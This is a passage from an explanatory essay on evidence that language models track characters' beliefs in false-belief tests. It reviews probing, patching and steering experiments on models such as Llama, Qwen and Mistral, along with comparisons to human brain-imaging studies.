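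Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions in which each feature of the options had a randomly generated weight, so that one feature might count four times as much as another. Singh and colleagues report that the models then described these weights accurately, and they consider the controls against guessing from the prompt strong. Nobody had written down those weights to explain a choice, so imitation of human explanations cannot account for the result. But training may have given the models both the weights and a stored description of them. A model could then repeat this description without observing how it makes a particular decision, as a person might know from old bank statements that they spend too much on books.

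Researchers could use the same design for theory of mind. They could train a model, only on examples, to predict the behavior of characters who follow an invented rule, such as believing the opposite of whatever they last heard from someone in a hat. In a new conversation, they would then ask it how it makes its predictions. If it described the invented rule, it could not have copied the explanation from human text. If it predicted correctly but talked about what the characters had seen, as people do when they explain Sally's mistake, its explanation would resemble Claude's account of carrying the 1.

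In that experiment, the researchers would know which rule they had trained the model to follow. Nobody chose the process by which an ordinary model answers "basket", so researchers can check its explanation only after finding out how the network produced the answer. If they find that the network uses what Sally believes and wants, that would be evidence of a mental model whether or not the explanation was right.

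## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can record every number a downloadable model computes between reading a story and choosing an answer. They can also change some of those numbers partway through and see whether the answer changes. This lets them test whether the model represents what Sally believes and uses that representation to answer "basket".

### How information moves through a network

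Most language models are transformers, a design that Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which researchers call its activity. At first the list records only the token's general meaning. It then passes through a series of layers, each of which adds information to it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to calculate a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next, and converts the scores into probabilities.

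Each layer has dozens of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier token. The query works like a search request, and the keys work like labels. The head copies information to the current token from earlier tokens whose keys match the query. In the phrase "a scared, winged creature", a head might copy information from the two adjectives to "creature", which makes "darts" a more likely next word than "debates". The rest of the layer processes each token separately, combining what the heads have collected and adding facts that the network learned in training.

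When a model answers the question about Sally, some heads have to bring either "basket" or "box" from the story to the end of the question. Researchers want to know what determines which word the heads bring.

### Reading information out and changing it

A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a fact from a network's activity. To look for beliefs, researchers run the network on many stories, each followed by a statement, and label each statement according to whether the character believes it. The probe learns how much weight to give each number in the activity:

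score = (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + … + constant

A positive score means the character believes the statement. In an invented example where the activity has only two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is −0.5. Activity of (1, 0.5) scores 1 ("believes"), and activity of (0.2, 0.8) scores −0.9 ("doesn't believe"). If the probe also classifies new stories correctly, the activity contains information about the character's belief, or about something correlated with it.

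But the network may not use that information. Beckmann and Queloz retell a thought experiment about a crow that overhears two friends calling out their moves in the board game Othello. The crow starts calling out legal moves too. The friends find seeds on its perch, arranged like the discs on their board. They move some of the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. This response is much better evidence that the crow was using the seeds than the original arrangement was.

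Researchers have done an equivalent experiment with Othello-GPT, a small network that learned Othello only from lists of moves. Using probes, they could read the state of every square from the network's activity. When they changed the activity that represented a disc, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Researchers can make this kind of intervention by *patching* or *steering*. In patching, they run the network on two stories and copy some of the activity from one run into the other. In steering, they add a fixed pattern to the activity, as Lindsey did with the pattern for bread. Another such pattern is the average difference in activity between stories with false beliefs and stories with true ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers sometimes treat a probe's success as evidence of what an intervention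 would do. If the network answers from a story template, changing what the probe found will not change the answer.

A changed answer isn't always informative. If researchers copy all the activity at the last token from a story whose answer is "box" into the model's run on another story, the model will say "box" whatever method it uses. In the most convincing experiments, researchers therefore predict that copying will produce an answer that is wrong for both stories.

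### Early evidence from probes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes and steering on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model of the time. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained two probes on each attention head, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether Noor believed it.

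Many heads contained information about whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Noor believes the statement about almond milk if she saw the swap, and the one about oat milk if she didn't, so these probes could not have succeeded just by detecting the words "does not see". A weighted sum can't determine her belief from separate information about whether she saw the swap and which milk the statement mentions, so the network must have at least partly combined the two.

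The researchers then steered the heads and tested the model on questions about what characters believed. The model was correct on both versions if it gave the right answer both when the character saw the change and when the character missed it.

| Pattern added to the activity | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
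| "The character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| "This is not true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "The character believes this, but it is not true" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The third row shows why decoding is weak evidence. The probes could read the character's belief from these heads, but adding the pattern they had found for that belief made almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the truth may have overpowered the added pattern.

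The last row is better evidence, because a model that had only come to prefer the old state would not improve on both versions. The steering may have weakened a bias towards reality and let a distinction that the network already made affect its answer. The result was less clear for a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, because a shift in preference would produce the same pattern. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% when the character missed the change but fell from 73% to 63% when the character saw it, and the share of cases in which it got both versions right barely moved, from 37% to 38%.

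### How a model links characters to what they know

Zhu and colleagues located information about beliefs inside the network, but did not show how the network computed it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps of that computation, mainly in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Its stories have two characters and two objects. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If neither can see the other, Bob believes that the bottle contains beer and has no belief about the cup, so the right answer when asked what he believes the cup contains is "unknown".

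The researchers propose that the model answers a question about Bob's bottle in four steps.

1. *It numbers things by order of mention.* Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. *It binds them together.* The network copies the numbers for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", which now carries the label "first character, first object" as well as its own number, "first drink".
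3. *It looks up the label.* The question brings the numbers for Bob and the bottle to the last token. They match the label at "beer", and the network retrieves the number "first drink".
4. *It fetches the word.* The network uses "first drink" to find and copy the word "beer".

The model thus first retrieves a reference to the answer, and only then the answer itself. Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a "lookback".

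To test the last two steps, they used a story in which the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. They also wrote a partner story with the characters and objects in reverse order and different drinks, so the answer to the same question was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activity at the last token from the partner story into the original. If that activity contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contained only the reference "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

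When the researchers copied activity from layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When they copied it from layers after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The network therefore seems to replace the reference with the word between layers 52 and 56. It is hard to see why a model that had memorised an answer or linked the question directly to a word would answer "beer".

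The researchers tested the binding by reversing the order of the story's two sentences, which changes the numbering but not who filled what. They then copied the activity at each drink in the reversed story to the same drink in the original, which swapped the drinks' numbers without changing the words. When the copied activity came from layers 33 to 38, the model answered with the other drink, as predicted.

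In another test, the researchers swapped the numbers at the characters and objects. The swap had little effect when the network could update the labels at the drinks, because the labels and the question's references changed together and still matched. When the researchers held the labels fixed, the model looked up the wrong drink.

### What changes when one character can see another

Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he also knows that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the network marks the sentence about who can see whom, and that later tokens use this mark to retrieve information about the character Bob observed.

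The researchers tested this by copying the network's activity from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which that character could not. If the mark worked as proposed, the answer should change from "unknown" to the contents of the other character's container.

| Where the researchers copied activity | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about seeing | 10 to 23 |
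| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both places | From 10 onwards |

Copying to one place did not work between layers 24 and 31. The researchers think the two places held matching copies of the mark at those layers, so changing only one broke the match. Copying to both kept the match, so it worked throughout. What the network retrieves about the observed character is less certain. The researchers think it is the character's number, but a story with only two characters can't settle this.

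These experiments are strong evidence that the model's answers depend on an internal record of what each character has had a chance to learn. They are weaker evidence that the model inferred on its own how people form beliefs, because the prompt included the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe. The characters in the restaurant also never hold false beliefs, although Bob may have no belief about the cup.

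The researchers therefore repeated some of the tests on the set of stories that includes Noor and her milk, where characters do have false beliefs. They found similar steps in similar layers. But the patterns of activity that held the references differed considerably between the two sets, so the model did not use one fixed pattern for belief information.

The same steps also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and in the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. All three models had scored above 80%, while many smaller ones had failed. With three characters and three objects, they still succeeded when no character could see another, but none was reliable when some characters could see others.

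### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

A model might use the mechanism that Prakash and colleagues found to answer any question that requires matching one thing to another. Sahin and colleagues wrote three versions of the same problem to test how much of the machinery for beliefs is also used in tasks that don't involve minds.

- *Belief.* Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
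- *Photograph.* A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where does the photograph show it?
- *Code.* A Python program makes a list called *a* and a separate copy called *b*. It then changes an item in *a*. What is the corresponding item in *b*?

The right answer in each version is the old value. Each version is paired with one in which the right answer is the new value, because Alice sees the truck move, the photographer arrives after the move, or the program makes *b* a second name for the same list instead of a copy.

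Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 1,920 attention heads. Sahin and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time between matched prompts. Some pairs had the same right answer but differed in whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. For example, Alice might miss a move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in one story and see a move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the other. The right answer is "Elm Avenue" in both stories. If a head's output indicates that Alice's belief is out of date, copying it from the first story to the second should push the answer towards Juniper Lane, the second story's old location.

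The heads with the largest effects in this test were mostly in layers 29 to 35. Other pairs of stories changed the right answer but not whether the belief was up to date, and the most important heads for these were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The network thus seems to detect a mismatch between the belief and the world first and retrieve the answer later. When two stories differed in both ways, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two separate tests, with a correlation of 0.98 across all heads.

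Sahin and colleagues then compared the tasks by correlating the effects of the 1,920 heads in one with their effects in another.

| What differed between the prompts | Belief and photograph | Belief and code | Photograph and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was a mismatch | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| The right answer | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The heads that detected a mismatch for beliefs overlapped more with those for Python lists than with those for photographs. A second model, Gemma-2-27B-it, also had an earlier and a later group of heads, and some of its heads detected a mismatch for both beliefs and photographs.

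### Steering beliefs with photographs

Similar heads could still carry different signals in each task. To test this, the researchers selected 22 heads that mattered for mismatches in belief stories. They measured how the heads' activity differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, then added that difference to their activity while the model answered questions about beliefs. They did the same with differences from belief stories and from code.

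The researchers measured the effect in logits. A change of one logit in the difference between two answers multiplies the odds between them by about 2.7. Steering with photographs moved the model towards the wrong answer about beliefs by 23.2 logits more than random steering of the same strength. Steering with beliefs moved it by 20.9 and steering with code by 15.6. Even the smallest of these shifts multiplies the odds by about 6 million. When the researchers gave each head a pattern meant for another head, the effect was at most one logit.

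The signal transferred better in some directions than in others. The next table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of steering a task with its own pattern.

| Task the model was answering | Pattern from beliefs | Pattern from photographs | Pattern from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The tasks therefore share part of a signal, but code may need something that beliefs and photographs don't supply.

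A large change in logits also doesn't guarantee a different answer. In another experiment, the researchers added or removed the mismatch pattern just before most of the heads that fetch the answer. Adding it to stories in which Alice's belief was true reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, while a random pattern reduced it only to 85.8%. Removing it from stories in which Alice's belief was false shifted the answers by 13.5 logits on average, but accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about as much as with a random pattern. The right answer had started with such a large lead in logits that even a shift of this size rarely changed the model's answer.

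The same experiment showed that the signal works partly, but not entirely, by directing the later heads to a place in the text. Removing the signal made those heads attend more to the truck's current location than to the old one, and adding it had the opposite effect. Restoring the heads' original queries undid 21% of the shift in the false-belief stories and 58% in the true-belief ones, compared with 5% and 7% for restoring the queries of other heads.

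### What the shared mechanism rules out

Much the same heads handled stories about mistaken people and a Python list, which has no characters or plot. Patterns from code also changed the model's answers about Alice. This is good evidence against simple recall and against a plot template tied to one kind of story, since either should rely on parts of the network specific to such stories.

A more abstract template is harder to rule out. The old location always came first in the belief and photograph stories, so the heads might have signalled "choose the first place" rather than a mismatch. Sahin and colleagues separated the two possibilities using the code, where they could move items freely. The heads' activity correlated strongly with whether the list was a copy (0.85) and only weakly with the item's position (0.21 at most). The heads also still changed the answer when both programs had their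 answers at the same position.

The remaining template would be something like "if this record missed the update, give the old value". Because it would have to cover trucks, hair colours, photographs and program variables, it would hardly differ from general-purpose tracking.

The results leave open whether any machinery is specific to minds. The heads they identify also work on photographs and code, so finding them doesn't show that such machinery exists. A correlation of 0.76 means that the heads' effects in the photograph task account for about 58% of the variation in their effects in the belief task. Some of the rest may be noise, but some may come from heads that deal only with beliefs.

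Specialised machinery could also act earlier. Before the network can signal that Alice's belief is out of date, it has to infer from her driving away that she doesn't know about the move. For the photograph, it only has to compare the time of the picture with the time of the move. Sahin and colleagues patched the heads only at the last token, and the network may already have made the inference about Alice by then. Prakash and colleagues found a mark for who can see whom in much earlier layers, which may be part of that inference.

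*Mechanist* (2026) reports that models have two separable sets of attention heads for belief states, and that these heads emerged gradually during initial training. Adjusting them improved the models' reasoning about beliefs and made only 1.1% to 1.4% of previously correct predictions wrong. Repeating the photograph and code tests on these heads would show whether they are specific to beliefs.

### The same comparison in people

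Brain researchers have long compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* gives a typical pair. In one, Julia sees an ice cream van go towards the lake and doesn't see it turn off to the town hall. In the other, she photographs the van by a pond before it moves to the market place. Participants read such stories in a scanner that measures blood flow, and researchers subtract the brain activity during photograph stories from the activity during belief stories.

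*Taking common ground into account* found more activity for beliefs in several regions, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, roughly above and behind the ears. Many researchers take the response on the right side as evidence of machinery for thinking about minds. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* still uses the comparison to measure theory of mind.

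Qwen therefore seems to differ from people, but the two methods test for different things. Subtracting the photograph activity removes whatever the two tasks have in common, so it can't reveal a general mechanism for outdated information even if people have one. Sahin and colleagues were looking for that common part. People may have both a general mechanism and something extra for minds.

It is also uncertain how specialised the human regions are. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* notes that researchers have also linked the temporoparietal junction to non-mental perspectives. It describes a study in which the medial prefrontal cortex, which also responds to false-belief stories, was equally active for stories about a person's appearance. *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT* discusses the proposal that the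 upper part of the left junction responds to differences in perspective, including differences in what two people can see. Because a scanner only records activity, these findings are closer to probe results than to intervention results.

The photograph is also an imperfect control. Julia is wrong about where the van is now, but the photograph correctly shows where it was, so the photograph task doesn't require the reader to represent a mistake.

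The brain and network signals differ more clearly in what they contain. Sahin and colleagues cite evidence that activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflects which situation a person has in mind, whether or not the person is right about it. By contrast, the activity of Qwen's mismatch heads in the code task reflected whether the list was an outdated copy but contained almost no information about the answer (a correlation of 0.06). This suggests that the network and the brain divide the computation among their parts differently, which counts against computation matching but not against a mental model.

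### Whether a general mechanism can be a mental model

A general-purpose tool can represent beliefs. A spreadsheet can hold prices or train times, but one that lists what each of six witnesses thinks happened records their beliefs. For a language model's internal states to represent beliefs in this way, they must be tied to particular people, change with what those people learn, and affect the model's predictions.

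Llama's record meets these conditions in the simple stories of Prakash and colleagues. It keeps Bob's drink separate from Carla's, gives Bob access to Carla's drink if he can see her, and affects the answer when researchers alter it. The evidence from Sahin and colleagues is weaker on the first condition because they ask about only one person's belief in each story, so a signal that something is out of date might not be tied to a particular person. An OLMo 2 model made this kind of mistake when its answer about what Marta thought depended on what David had missed. Sahin and colleagues suggest testing stories in which Alice and Bob have different outdated beliefs.

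These experiments provide evidence only for the part of a mental model that deals with beliefs. The questions about Alice and Sally already include what each of them wants, and nobody wants anything from the bottle or the cup.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three degrees of understanding in a network, which offer a way to describe such partial success. In *conceptual understanding*, one internal pattern represents the same thing across different presentations, as when a single pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. In *state-of-the-world understanding*, the network connects such patterns into facts and can update them, as Othello-GPT does with its board. In *principled understanding*, the network replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure that generates them.

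Their example of principled understanding is a small network that learned a form of addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to answer new ones correctly. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle, and that training then gradually removed the memorised answers.

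Tracking who knows what belongs to the middle degree of understanding. Principled understanding of minds would require a procedure that can predict an action from any combination of belief and desire, and these studies did not test for one.

Even if a network has a good procedure, it may not always use it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel and range from memorised text to general rules. In one case, researchers found a circuit that correctly judged whether an argument was logically valid, but it was often overridden by other mechanisms that responded to how plausible the argument sounded. Such competition might also explain why GPT-4 scored zero on stories with transparent containers.

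Beckmann and Queloz also describe a method that could help separate recall from reasoning. Researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered only for a few specific inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite text, but could still largely reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given. If such a model still passed false-belief tests, recall would be a poor explanation of its success.

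### What the experiments leave untested

Sahin and colleagues used two models of 14 and 27 billion parameters, and steered only the smaller one. The 405-billion-parameter Llama is much larger, but it dates from 2024. Outsiders cannot examine the strongest current models in this way, though their developers could run the same tests. These models may have learned other methods, and part of the process may take place in their written reasoning.

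The stories were also few and simple. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates, and Prakash and colleagues used four. In Sahin and colleagues' stories, the world changes once and there are two possible answers. No character is told something false after seeing the truth or has beliefs about another character's beliefs. The mechanism might break down in the more complicated stories that ExploreToM generates, on which much stronger models than Qwen2.5-14B have failed.

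The choice of hypothesis also limits the conclusions. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the network behaved as if it followed a procedure they had written down. It did, which makes that procedure much more likely than a simple association between words, but another procedure could make the same predictions. For example, Sahin and colleagues point out that their stories have only two locations, so they can't easily tell whether their signal points to a particular place or just biases the later heads towards one of the two. Stories with three or more locations would help.

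Steering can also disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the hypothesis. Adding the mismatch pattern while the model processed stories without any beliefs lowered the average probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.63. At one and a half times the strength, the model gave neither of the two locations as its answer to more than half of the true-belief stories. Comparisons with random patterns account for some of this disruption, but patching avoids more of it because it uses activity the network itself produced.

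Patching could also test for the missing desire. Suppose Alice wants tacos and thinks the truck is on Elm Avenue, so the model predicts that she will take Elm Avenue rather than Juniper Lane. In a partner story, she wants to avoid Bob, who is always in his truck. If the network represents her desire separately, copying only that activity into the first story should change the prediction to Juniper Lane. Copying only the belief that the truck is on Juniper Lane should have the same effect. Copying both should return the prediction to Elm Avenue, because Alice would then be avoiding a truck she believes is on Juniper Lane. A network that only retrieves where she thinks the truck is would get this last case wrong.
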